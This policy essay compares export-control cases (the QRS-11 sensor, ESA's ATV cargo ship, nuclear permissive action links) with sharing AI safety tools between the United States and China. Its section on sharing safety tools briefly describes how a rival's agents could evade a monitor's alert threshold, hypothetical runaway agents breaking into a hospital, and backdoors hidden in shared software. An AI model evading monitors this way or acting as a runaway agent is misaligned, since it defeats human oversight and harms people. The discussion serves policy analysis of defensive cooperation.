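Airliners carry a standby instrument so that pilots who can't see the horizon in cloud can keep the aircraft level if the main displays fail. Several Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer types used one from Thales Avionics, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*.

The Thales instrument contained the QRS-11, a gyroscope on a chip with no moving parts, made by a division of a Californian company. The gyroscope measures how fast an aircraft is turning, and an instrument can add up these measurements over time to work out how far the aircraft has tilted. For example, an aircraft that rolls at 2 degrees a second for 5 seconds has tilted by 10 degrees.

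A missile also has to track its own movements, and the guidance system of the American Maverick missile used the same chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Fined Over Export of Products With Military Uses*. On 30 July 1993 the State Department determined that the chip's capabilities were inherently military, so it came under the ITAR, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006).

The ITAR generally still control a listed part after a manufacturer builds it into a larger product, and they have no equivalent of the EAR's 25 per cent threshold for American content. Export lawyers call this the "see-through rule", because officials look through the product to the part inside. Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* puts the price of the sensor at $2,000 and that of the airliner at $100 million or more. The sensor was therefore at most 0.002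 per cent of the aircraft's value, but the whole aircraft needed an arms-export licence.

### Boeing's settlement

Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing shipped overseas 94 airliners containing the QRS-11, including 19 to China, according to the State Department charges described in The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). American law specifically banned exporting listed military items to China.

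Boeing's lawyers argued that the State Department had no jurisdiction over the aircraft. The argument had some basis, since civil airliners normally come under the Commerce Department. But according to the Export Compliance Training Institute, Boeing kept exporting without licences after the State Department told it to stop. It could have applied for the licences while disputing jurisdiction.

The government was divided. In 2003, President Bush approved the sale of some Boeing 737s to China under a waiver of the ban on military-related sales. Two members of Congress, Henry Hyde and Tom Lantos, said that Boeing still needed a State Department licence and that China still had to give assurances it would not divert the chips to military use. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2004) that the department had wanted the aircraft delivered on time because the sale was extremely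 important to Boeing.

Boeing settled in 2006 for $15 million, one of the largest fines any company had paid for breaking these rules. It also had to appoint an outside compliance official and hire independent auditors, partly because it had not fully complied after settling earlier violations. The State Department decided not to bar the company from government contracts. A few months before, according to The Seattle Times, Boeing's general counsel had told its executives that export control was the "biggest issue we face". Two other American companies, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, agreed to pay $7 million over the same sensor.

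The reported charges concern missing licences, not the transfer of a sensor from an airliner to a missile by China. Buying an airliner would be a very expensive way to get a sensor, but airlines also buy spare instruments, which cost much less. The assurances that Hyde and Lantos wanted would have dealt with the risk of diversion to missiles more directly than a licence for each aircraft.

### Moving the sensor to civilian rules

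In January 2004, two years before Boeing settled, the State Department amended the ITAR so that it no longer covered certain sensors of this type when they were part of a standby instrument for civil aircraft. The Commerce Department took over export licensing for two versions of the QRS-11 on 9 February. The table is based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004).

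| What the company exports | Department in charge | When it needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor for any other use | State | Under the ITAR, as before |
| A sensor only for building into a foreign-made standby instrument | Commerce | Everywhere except Canada |
| A finished standby instrument or airliner containing the sensor | Commerce | For countries under anti-terrorism controls |
| Know-how for developing or producing the sensor | State | Under the ITAR, as before |

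An airliner containing the sensor no longer needed an arms licence for export to China, but a sensor sold on its own still did if the buyer wanted it for any other use. This distinction was sensible because a missile builder would much rather have a box of sensors than one sealed inside an instrument, and would most want the instructions for making them.

The Commerce Department controlled the finished products unusually tightly. It allowed no licence exceptions for the instrument and removed the usual threshold for American content. An airliner built in Europe or Brazil therefore remained subject to the EAR if its standby instrument contained the sensor, even if almost everything else on board was foreign.

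The new rule also covered only standby instruments, so a manufacturer that put the same sensor in a primary flight instrument was still exporting a military item. Companies began asking about using the sensor in primary instruments and in automatic flight control. The State Department released both uses from military control in June 2007, and the Commerce Department issued its matching rule five months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) lists one pair of model numbers for flight instruments and a different pair for automatic flight control.

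Export Law Blog also pointed out that the State Department's exemption could apply to other quartz rate sensors, while the Commerce Department's entry named only the QRS-11. A competing sensor in the same kind of instrument therefore had no clear place in the civilian rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security again revised its controls on certain quartz rate sensors in a rule that took effect on 31 December 2016, more than 23 years after the State Department's original determination.

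These rules may have discouraged manufacturers from choosing the QRS-11, because a foreign company that wanted to avoid American licensing had a reason to use another sensor, even a less accurate one. But there is no public evidence that any airliner had a worse standby instrument as a result.

### A cargo ship bound for the Space Station

The space station case concerned what engineers could tell each other. The European Space Agency (ESA) had built the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed 20-tonne spacecraft that would carry supplies to the station and dock by itself. If it malfunctioned during its approach, it could hit the crewed station.

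Congress had ordered an independent review of anything that might destroy the station, harm its crew or force them to leave. The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force (IISTF) reported in February 2007 and called the plan for the ATV's first flight "ambitious". The spacecraft would go straight to an occupied station without a test flight. Two earlier missions had tried automated approaches. A Japanese satellite succeeded only after a month of repairs and adjustments in orbit, and a NASA spacecraft collided with its target.

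ESA and NASA had three layers of protection for the flight:

- The ATV would test its safety functions far from the station, before it needed them.
- Its design could tolerate two failures without endangering the station.
- The crew and ground controllers would watch the approach and respond to anything unexpected.

The task force thought this was sound, but the last layer depended on people in several countries understanding each other. The ATV's control centre was in Toulouse, and the station's were in Moscow and Houston. For new cargo ships in general, the task force listed a requirement that the crew and ground controllers be able to abort an approach. An abort command has much the same purpose as a kill switch, and people can only use it well if they know what a dangerous approach looks like.

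Contractors made up most of NASA's operations workforce, and export rules restricted what they could tell the Europeans. The station's hardware came under the EAR, but the State Department had put the new transfer vehicles, including the ATV, on the US Munitions List, so technical help with the ATV came under the ITAR. In a comment on *NASA Reveals Purported Solution to Its ITAR Problems*, a post by the export lawyer Burns (2007), a former Boeing export official said the department counted only equipment attached to the station as part of it, not spacecraft that served it.

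### Why the partners wouldn't sign

An American company that wants to give this kind of help to foreigners needs a contract called a technical assistance agreement, which under the State Department's *ITAR Part124* may not take effect without the department's written approval. On the station, each contractor needed approval for each relationship with a foreign agency or company. The task force accepted that aerospace companies were used to this, but said approvals often came with so many limits that managers could not work flexibly.

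ESA objected mostly to the terms the American companies had written. André Farand, the agency's export-control specialist, told SpaceNews in 2007 that ten companies would send ten agreements, often substantially different. Some would have overridden ESA's immunity from certain American laws. Others covered only Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, where the agency ran its station work, and left out its headquarters in Paris. Taken literally, these agreements would have barred an ESA engineer in the Netherlands from discussing the work with a Spanish colleague. Some of ESA's contractors had signed agreements that prevented them from talking to ESA.

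Correcting an agreement could take months, even if only an address changed. Farand thought some companies lacked experience with international organisations. The companies also had reason to be cautious, because they would be penalised if an engineer said too much. A company lawyer who drafts an agreement too narrowly risks little, but may cause serious problems for the people who have to run the spacecraft.

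According to Farand, ESA had worked on the station for 15 years without this problem. The partners' treaty-level agreements of 1988 and 1998 covered exchanges between government employees, and ESA relied on them until 2004, when American companies began asking it to sign separate agreements. As contractors took on a larger role, much of the safety knowledge was no longer covered by the governments' agreements.

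The task force called the situation "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operations of the Station". It asked the State Department for an immediate exemption so that NASA's contractors could talk directly with the foreign partners and their contractors. The exemption would have covered safety reviews, data about the new cargo ships, and flight operations, including fixing faults. The task force also wanted the government to review whether the ITAR approval process was achieving its aims.

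### Did the restrictions endanger the station?

NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had written to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice in December 2006 asking for relief. He had no answer by early April, so NASA prepared to use more of its own employees, who could share certain technical data under existing exemptions. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, told SpaceNews that the agency could "get by" this way, but that support from a team of only civil servants would be "less than desired".

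Berger (2007) reported in *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission* that NASA was training them by May. Gerstenmaier said the rules would be especially difficult if something went wrong during the flight, when controllers would need to share data quickly.

Burns doubted that the workaround was legal, because he knew of no exemption that let civil servants export technical data. Farand's account suggests the partners had a better legal basis than Burns assumed, at least for exchanges between the space agencies. Burns also doubted that filing the agreements was an extraordinary burden for NASA. He may be right about the paperwork, but the objection was also that foreign agencies could not accept the terms.

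In July, Tommy Holloway, the retired station manager who led the task force, told Congress that the problem remained. He said that the restrictions "severely hampered" contractors' ability to discuss vehicle operations with the partners, and that the State Department needed to act that summer (Holloway, 2007, *Opening Statement By Tommy Holloway*). It is unclear whether the department ever granted the exemption. The first ATV launched on 9 March 2008 and docked safely the following month.

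The successful flight does not settle whether the task force was right, because a plan with a one-in-ten chance of serious trouble will still work nine times out of ten. But the task force described no near miss, and no safety review that the rules had stopped. Farand knew of no major delivery for the station that ESA's refusals had substantially delayed, and Holloway called the station programme "robust and sound" on safety. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the restrictions replaced some of the most experienced people with others who knew the work less well, before a flight with little room for error.

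There was a security reason for some control, since a spacecraft that can approach another in orbit by itself might also be able to approach a rival's satellite. Gerstenmaier accepted the need to protect technology with military uses but thought some of the rules caused more trouble than they were worth. The security argument was weaker for the ATV than for an American spacecraft, because ESA was responsible for developing it and already knew how it worked.

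### What the government later allowed

In 2010 the Commerce Department gave the space station some relief. A notice in the Federal Register (2010) created a licence exception for station equipment needed at short notice at a foreign launch site. NASA was about to retire the Space Shuttle and would have to send more spare parts on foreign rockets. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that even an expedited licence might not come in time for a launch, and that the failure of a basic part could endanger the people on board the station.

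The exception applied only when the equipment had to be at the launch site within 45 days of the exporter receiving the full request, and only for launches from France, Japan, Kazakhstan or Russia. Only organisations involved in the launch could receive the equipment. Equipment that missed its flight could stay near the site for six months, with one possible extension. Foreign manufacturers could not use the exception to get parts for their own products. A version remains in the EAR, in the eCFR section *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

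The exception helped with broken equipment, but it would not have resolved the task force's 2007 complaint, which was about conversations under the ITAR, because it covers only goods under the EAR. An American company could use it to send a replacement pump to a launch site in Japan, but not to explain a fault in a Japanese cargo ship to the engineers who built it.

In October 2024 the State Department proposed exemptions to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024) for civil space work. One would let companies transfer certain controlled items and provide technical help within US government space programmes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). That is much closer to what the task force requested 17 years earlier. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a proposed exemption left out launch vehicles because the same technology can deliver weapons.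 It is unclear whether the State Department has adopted its proposal.

Foust writes in *A step forward in space export control reform* that the station "has long been exempted from ITAR" and that the 2024 proposals would extend relief to the commercial stations that NASA wants to replace it. The quoted claim fits the station's own hardware, which the task force placed under the EAR in 2007, but not the cargo ships, where the problem arose.

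Another security law threatened the station's supplies. The Iran Non-Proliferation Act of 2000, which aimed to stop Russia from helping Iran's weapons programmes, restricted NASA's purchases of Russian spacecraft services, which NASA would need more than ever after the Shuttle retired. The task force expected the planned flights from 2010 onwards to carry about 54 tonnes less cargo than the station needed, and warned that NASA might have to abandon it. In 2005, Congress had amended the law to allow purchases through 2011. The task force identified the safety problem years before that permission expired, and advised NASA to ask in early 2009 for an extension.

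### Explaining why a rocket failed

The exemption that the task force wanted would have covered help with faults, because explaining a failure can be a form of technical assistance. The State Department had already charged an American satellite manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, over such help after a Chinese rocket carrying its Intelsat 708 satellite failed at launch in February 1996. The dispute also led to a change in the ITAR.

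Investigators study why a rocket failed to prevent another failure. But space rockets and long-range missiles use much of the same technology, so advice that makes one more reliable may improve the other. An investigator can give away valuable information, without handing over any American equipment, by telling the rocket's builders which of their explanations for the failure is wrong.

### How close are these cases to AI?

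The rules covered the sensor because of its design, whereas in the other two cases they controlled what people knew and might say.

| Safety work | Route of capture | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Standby instrument with a QRS-11 | Design | A safety filter built on a controlled model |
| Preparing for the ATV's first flight | Content | Foreign testers discussing a model's flaws with its developer |
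| Reviewing the Intelsat 708 failure | Content | Explaining why an AI agent's attack failed |

If the government restricted a model's weights, a filter built from that model could be in the same position as the standby instrument. Officials could relax the control when the filter was part of a finished product, as they did with the sensor. But unlike a sensor removed from an airliner, a filter's weights can be copied endlessly once someone extracts them, so a similar rule for AI would have to ensure that customers could use the filter without being able to extract its weights. The developer could do this by running the filter on its own servers, for example.

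AI filters also change much faster than aircraft parts. The 2007 sensor rules identified particular model numbers, and the Commerce Department took five months to catch up with the State Department. In June 2026, Anthropic trained and released a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A rule that listed approved versions would probably be out of date by the time it was published, and a developer might have to choose between the approved filter and the better one.

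The ATV dispute is more like what happened to UK AISI, the British institute that tests AI models. In both cases, American rules limited communication between an allied government's specialists and the company employees who knew a system well. NASA could partly work around this by having civil servants speak in place of its contractors. CAISI, the American government's civilian testing body, could perhaps do the same with British testers, but its staff do not build the models and would often have to ask the developer for answers.

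ESA was also in a much stronger position than UK AISI. It was responsible for the ATV, NASA needed the cargo, and the partners had signed agreements about sharing data. UK AISI depends on companies for access to their models. The ATV's partners also had more than a year between NASA's request for relief and the launch, while the order on the two Claude models took effect within hours, too quickly for anyone to train a replacement team.

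Reviewing a failed rocket is like grading a model's answer about weapons or investigating an attack by AI agents, because explaining what went wrong can mean sharing controlled know-how. An American who tells a foreign laboratory why its agent failed to break into a network may help the laboratory prevent or improve the next attempt. For cyber incidents, the American export rules have exempted some of this know-how since March 2022, if the recipient is responsible for dealing with the incident. The exemption does not cover corrections to a model's advice on biological weapons.

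## Can a safety device be shared with a rival when its design is secret?

A country can often share the idea behind a safety device while keeping the design secret, and sometimes the idea is all a rival needs. The best-documented example is the coded lock for nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the early 1960s, but after 2001 it decided not to give the technology to Pakistan. The two cases help show which AI safety tools the United States and China could share.

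### A lock for a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code. Guards can keep thieves away from a bomb, but they might misuse it themselves. With a PAL, soldiers can store and move the weapon while a higher authority keeps the code.

The earliest PALs were fairly simple combination locks. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so someone who tried one every ten seconds would open it within 28 hours. Many later PALs have longer codes and shut themselves down after a few wrong entries. Even with a four-digit code, a thief who gets only five tries has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it.

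A thief with tools could ignore the code and rewire the weapon, so designers put the lock deep inside, where nobody can bypass it without taking the weapon apart. Some PALs also encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some weapons wreck themselves without a nuclear explosion if anyone tampers with them.

These protections are why the details are secret. An engineer who tells another country where to put the lock has to explain how the warhead arms and fires, and which parts a thief could work around. In the United States, that information is Restricted Data. An enemy who knew exactly how the lock worked might also find a way to open it, or to make it disable the weapon during a war.

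Countries benefit when their rivals have good locks on their nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised launch could start a war neither government wanted. But a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units and keep them ready to fire. This was a concern with Pakistan, which many analysts believed kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Separate storage is a crude but good safeguard, and a lock that led Pakistan to abandon it might have made an accident more likely.

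### Telling the Soviet Union

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe. Americans had formal custody, but at some bases a single sentry stood between allied pilots and aircraft loaded with American bombs. On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks called permissive action links (PALs) for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held for American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that the locks would stop a mentally disturbed person from using a weapon and deter units from using theirs without orders in a crisis.

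American officials wanted the Soviet Union to install such locks too. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the subject in a public speech in December 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to the paper, this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

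The Soviet Union had its own weapons designers, so it could do a lot with a general description. They could learn what to build from an instruction like "Put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code at headquarters," which reveals almost nothing about American warheads. Soviet weapons later had coded locks, but it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to keep its officers under tight control.

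### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. In *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (The New York Times, 2007), Sanger and Broad reported that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million helping to protect the arsenal. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, none of which had to go inside a warhead. The administration also debated sharing PALs, but decided the law did not allow it.

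Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States has promised not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but the treaty counts it as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not exploded one before 1967. Explaining how to build the lock into a warhead might help a country make a bomb, even if the lock itself arguably doesn't. The Atomic Energy Act separately limits what the government may tell other countries about weapon design. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the newspaper that the secrecy objection was nonsense and that the United States should help any country with nuclear weapons to prevent their unauthorised use.

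American permission might not have been enough anyway. According to Sanger and Broad, the Pakistanis suspected that any American technology in their warheads could contain a secret kill switch. There is no public evidence that the United States planned one, but a kill switch would have been of obvious use to Washington, and Pakistan would have struggled to prove that a sealed American device did not contain one.

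Pakistan was also reluctant to reveal critical details of its arsenal. An American engineer fitting a modern lock to a Pakistani warhead would probably have needed to know how the warhead worked, so each government would have had to show the other something it wanted to hide. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks of Pakistani design, but outsiders cannot check this.

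### When is the idea enough?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that a shared interest in safety is not always enough for rivals to help each other. The kind of knowledge the safety technology requires also matters. If the technology is simple, the helper can explain the general idea and leave the other country to build its own version. A complex technology requires tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by doing the work and can't fully write down. To pass that on, specialists from the two countries need enough trust to work together closely without giving away their own secrets.

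This argument fits the Soviet case well but Pakistan less neatly. By 2001 PALs were far more complex, and American and Pakistani weapons scientists had no history of working together on warheads. But even a simple lock supplied by Americans would have faced the legal limits and the fear of a kill switch. The idea of a PAL had also been public for decades, so Pakistan could have used it without American help, and may have done so if its officials are telling the truth about their locks.

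Former enemies can share more than an idea, as the United States and Russia did in the 1990s. Their weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. This supports Ding's emphasis on relationships between specialists. However, the Cold War had just ended and Russia needed money, so the effect of those relationships is hard to separate from that of the change in politics.

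The Chinese case suggests that such relationships do not last on their own. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

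### Four risks of sharing AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation on AI safety by asking about four risks:

- Could the work make the most advanced AI systems more capable?
- Could it improve a rival's AI more than one's own?
- Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure?
- Could it give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

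They apply these questions to four areas of research and conclude that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Such a check can reveal less than an open-ended inspection, because both sides already know what the claim is. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems, and a partner who helps design the check could build in a way to cheat. The paper suggests developing the tools openly and paying people to find their flaws.

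Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident. Sharing them reveals little because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies can use standards to promote their own interests.

Much of the infrastructure for safety research, such as shared computers and software, would be just as useful for making AI more powerful. Evaluations can reveal what a country knows about weapons or cyberattacks, and a joint test may require giving the partner special access to a model.

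These verdicts are the authors' judgements, and the paper does not measure the risks or weigh them against the benefits. It also says countries need not avoid the two harder areas altogether. Differences within an area can matter more than differences between areas. For example, a shared test for false or biased answers carries little risk, while a shared test for cyberattacks could reveal a lot.

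### What would each tool reveal?

Ding's distinction between an idea and the knowledge needed to use it can help sort particular tools. The table combines it with Bucknall and colleagues' four risks. The entries on safety filters and alert rules are inferences, because the paper does not assess them separately.

| Safety tool | What a country could share fairly safely | What the full version could reveal |
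|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to design, run and score a test | Techniques for getting the best performance from a model |
| Test sets | Questions on harmless subjects | Weapons knowledge, and a target for developers to train towards |
| Safety filters | The general design and broad subjects to block | Dangerous training examples, and gaps an attacker could use |
| Monitoring code | Programs that record and search an agent's actions | The rules that trigger an alert |
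| Incident reports | What happened, when, and whether it is over | Unfixed software flaws and the abilities of an unreleased model |

A technique for testing a model can also improve it. Evaluators found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it perform much better on many tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the instruction is now built into the system prompts of some reasoning models. A rival that received a similar new technique for a weapons test could use it to improve its own models the same day.

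Test sets raise a different problem because copying a file of questions and answers takes no skill. Ding's concern with tacit knowledge is less relevant here, since the important secret is often written down. Instead of handing over the file, a country could run its test on a rival's model in a secure environment that hides the questions. Bucknall and colleagues say early versions of such environments suggest this is possible. The rival would still have to trust the environment with its model.

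A country can help others build a safety filter without giving them its secrets, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of nuclear warning signs. Sharing such a list with China would be riskier, because even the list shows which questions American weapons experts consider important. A general explanation of how to build a filter would reveal much less, and Chinese experts could write their own list.

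Monitoring code is easier to share than the settings that go with it. A program that records every command an agent gives is useful to any developer. But if a rival also learned that the system raises an alert after twenty failed logins, the rival's agents could stop at nineteen. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on evaluating monitoring systems without the same risks as evaluating each other's models directly.

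The most useful incident report may be short. If runaway agents from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, where it came from and whether it had stopped. That might prevent retaliation without revealing anything about the model. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. The agents' logs would be more convincing, but they would also show how the agents got in.

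### Objections to sharing

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model both safer and more useful. A PAL, by contrast, does not make a bomb more powerful. A country that helps its rival control AI agents may also help the rival put them to work sooner, including in its army.

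This objection is strongest against sharing new training methods and weak against sharing a form for reporting incidents. It also matters less for methods already published, since keeping them out of official talks would protect very little. Much AI safety research is public. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and Bucknall and colleagues found that this includes work on AI safety.

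Another objection is that shared tests can reveal a country's weaknesses to its rival. If both countries run the same cyber test and exchange their results by subject, each learns which attacks the other's models cannot carry out, and perhaps which safeguards fail. They could share the test and keep the results private, but then neither would know whether the other had acted on what it found. Stating only that a model had passed would reveal less, if both sides could check the claim.

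China has had suspicions about Nvidia's chips similar to Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch. A Chinese company would have good reason to refuse a sealed American monitoring program. With software, though, the Americans could publish the source code and let Chinese engineers inspect it and build their own copy. The engineers might still miss some backdoors, but sharing the idea instead of the program would avoid that risk.

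### What have the United States and China agreed?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents, but there is no public evidence that they had exchanged any safety technology by 21 November 2026.

When American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation treated the fear of runaway AI as largely theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest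 in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi announced the new dialogue and the incident channel in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions sharing tests or software. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information each side would provide.

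These details will largely decide whether the channel is useful. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. He thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information.

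On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made the clearest promise of a technical exchange. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be limited to general procedures, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe to share. It is unlikely to include the models themselves, since even Britain's testing institute has had trouble getting access to new American ones.

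Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted passage does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for the military commitment is Bessent's account.

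The dispute over export controls has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest agreements might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

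## Which remedies have worked, and would they fit AI?

Two remedies have worked in practice. One is a standing permission, which lets people share controlled know-how for safety without a separate licence each time. The other is to let trusted outsiders read the secret material and publish what they can. A third remedy, the information barrier, measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Engineers have demonstrated information barriers, but no one has used either of the two best-known designs to check a weapon under a treaty.

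AI companies have started to use trusted outsiders. Standing permissions for AI safety work are mostly still proposals, apart from the cybersecurity licence exception. Information barriers for AI are untested.

### Permission in advance for nuclear safety

Under federal rules known as Part 810, American companies need the Energy Department's permission to help with a foreign nuclear reactor, partly because reactors make plutonium as they burn uranium. Some work needs a specific authorisation, and the nuclear industry has long complained that getting one can take more than a year. For other work, the department has given a general authorisation in advance, and a company only has to meet its conditions.

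The table shows three general authorisations useful for safety, from eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors.

| Work | Main conditions | If the department doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or correcting a radiological emergency | Significant danger to people off the site, no other way to meet it in the department's view, and written notice in advance | The authorisation applies after 48 hours |
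| Safety help for an existing civilian reactor abroad | IAEA safeguards or an equivalent, and a notice citing the safety standards involved | The authorisation does not apply |
| Sharing know-how with a foreign employee at an NRC-licensed site | Lawful work for a US employer, a confidentiality agreement and approval to enter the site unescorted | No reply is needed, but the employer must report to the department |

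None of these covers sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment.

In an emergency, the department's silence counts as consent. For ordinary safety help, the company needs written approval within 45 days. This difference seems reasonable, since a mistaken delay does much more harm in an emergency. But even 48 hours can be too long. At Fukushima in 2011, the first reactor building exploded about 25 hours after the earthquake. The department can reply sooner, but there is little public evidence of how often companies have used the emergency permission or how quickly it has worked.

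The evidence is better for software. MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, simulates how a reactor core overheats and melts and how much radioactive material escapes. Part 810 can cover such programs because its definition of technical data includes computer codes that can affect plutonium production.

Foreign regulators and research institutes usually get MELCOR by joining an NRC research programme under a cooperation agreement. They contribute money or research and agree not to pass the software on. Their analysts can then use it on their own reactors and report errors to the developers. After the Fukushima accident, institutes in several countries, including Spain and Switzerland, used MELCOR in an international study of how the reactors had melted down. The software stayed controlled, but the analysts didn't need new approval for each calculation.

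### What could AI copy from the nuclear rules?

The permission for foreign employees would probably be the most useful. Under a similar AI rule, a company could vet a British engineer once and then let her read controlled test transcripts and repair the safety filter.

The nuclear rule depends on checks that AI companies don't yet have to make. Before a nuclear plant lets someone in unescorted, it must check the person's background, arrange a psychological assessment, and test for drugs and alcohol. An AI company would choose its own checks unless the government set some, and a foreign intelligence service might try harder to get someone into a leading AI laboratory than into a power station. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour for biological testing that would also rely on screening and audits, but it is untested.

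The 45-day procedure would help less, because it could take as long as getting an ordinary export licence. A fixed deadline would make planning easier, but not if the government could let it pass without deciding. For AI, the rule would need either a shorter deadline or automatic approval when the government misses it.

An emergency permission could let an American laboratory quickly explain a dangerous model failure to a foreign government. The cybersecurity exception already allows much of this for hacking incidents, without notice. The new permission would matter more if a model had given someone a working method for making a pathogen and foreign health officials needed the details to prepare.

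The main risk of abuse is that a company calls ordinary technical help "safety". Part 810 limits this by requiring the company to name the standards that its help will address. AI has fewer agreed standards, and the same change to a model can make it both safer and more useful. An AI permission would be harder to abuse if it covered only a short list of activities, such as grading a dangerous-capability test or repairing a filter.

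### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. Inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but an exact measurement could have revealed design secrets, such as how much plutonium a weapon used.

The solution was to put an information barrier between the detectors and the inspectors. Russian engineers later built a prototype and demonstrated it to American colleagues in 2009. It worked in four steps:

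1. The host puts the sealed container inside a shielded chamber.
2. One detector measures gamma rays, which show what kinds of plutonium are present. Another counts neutrons, which help to show how much there is.
3. A computer inside the barrier compares the results with agreed thresholds.
4. Lights outside show green for a pass and red for a fail.

The prototype checked that plutonium was present, that there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Weapons designers prefer a low ratio because plutonium-240 gives off unwanted neutrons. The light would turn green for a container with 3 kilograms or one with 5, so the inspectors would not learn the actual mass.

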